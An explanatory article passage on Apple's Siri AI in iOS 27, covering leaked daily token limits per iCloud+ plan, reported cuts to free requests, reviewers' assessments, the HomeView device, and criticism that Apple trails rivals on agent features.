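Apple did not say how large the free allowance would be. At the end of November, pdfu, the developer who had found the chatbot code in iOS 27, put it at 20 tokens (units of usage) a day for each iPhone, and one question can use two, according to Gizchina's *Siri AI's 20-Token Daily Limit, Is it too small?* (2026). The table shows what that figure would mean for each iCloud+ plan, using the US prices and multipliers that Velasco listed.

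| iCloud+ plan | Monthly price | Increase over the free allowance | Tokens a day, if the leak is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or 50GB | Free, or the cheapest plan | None | 20 |
| 200GB | $2.99 | Up to 2 times | Up to 40 |
| 2TB | $9.99 | Up to 5 times | Up to 100 |
| 6TB | $29.99 | Up to 10 times | Up to 200 |
| 12TB | $59.99 | Up to 20 times | Up to 400 |

A device uses its free allowance before drawing on the paid one, which family members share on a first-come basis. Apple has kept plan prices the same, so people who already pay for 200GB or more of storage will get the higher limit at no extra cost. iCloud+ will not raise the limit in the UK, according to Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026).

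*Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%* (Chawake, 2026) reported that the leaked allowance would cut free users from 320 requests a day to 20. AppleInsider's *Siri AI limits are severely cut for iPhone users without iCloud+* (2026) reported a drop of up to 93 percent and said paying customers would lose out too. A fall from 320 to 20 is 93.75 percent, so the two articles are probably describing the same change.

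These numbers come from unreleased software, and Apple can change them before the final version. If it doesn't, many people will never notice the limit, because three or four requests a day fall well below it. But 20 tokens could cover only ten harder questions, which are the kind Siri AI was built to answer. Owners of newer iPhones may use up their tokens more slowly if their phones can handle more requests without a server.

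Velasco saw the limits as an attempt to "cash in" on Siri AI. Apple says the limits keep the service reliable for everyone. Both can be true, since every server request costs Apple money, and a paid plan covers that cost and discourages waste. Viticci's *Apple Details Siri AI Daily Usage Limits for 2027* quotes a passage from Apple's revised support page that still describes Siri AI as free for anyone with a supported device and language.

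### Reviews of Siri AI as a whole

Most reviewers agreed that Siri AI was far better than the old Siri, but they disagreed about how much that mattered. Velasco called it vastly improved in most situations. Engadget and Viticci were less enthusiastic, and Viticci was comparing it with ChatGPT and other rivals.

These opinions rest on limited measurements. Pogue chose his 125 requests himself and put them only to Siri, and Apple's graders compared its main server model only with Apple's earlier one, so neither test shows how Siri AI ranks against ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Anyone ranking them fairly would also have to decide how much weight to give questions about the user's own mail and messages, which an outside chatbot can answer only if the user gives it access.

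HomeView was a harder test of Siri AI because people rely more on speech when using a wall display. Gizchina reported that early reviewers liked the device but found that Siri AI still failed at some basic tasks, and it doubted that people would pay for more use of an assistant with these problems. MacRumors reported that Apple fixed some Siri bugs in a HomeView update later in November.

Another criticism is that Apple caught up with the chatbots of 2024 just as its rivals were moving on to agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision. Viticci made a similar complaint when he wished for an agent mode. With Siri AI, users normally have to ask for each task and wait for the result. The tools Apple began testing in November allow longer chains of actions, but if complex requests use up the daily allowance faster, a small allowance would make these tools less useful.

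How much this matters depends on how many people want an agent. In October, Greg Joswiak said Apple was not focused on making AI for the "lunatic fringe", according to a MacRumors headline. Most iPhone owners probably want a flight time or a door code more often than they want software to work unattended for an hour. But Apple took two years to deliver the features it announced in 2024, and it may have less time to deliver an agent if demand spreads beyond enthusiasts as quickly as demand for chatbots did.
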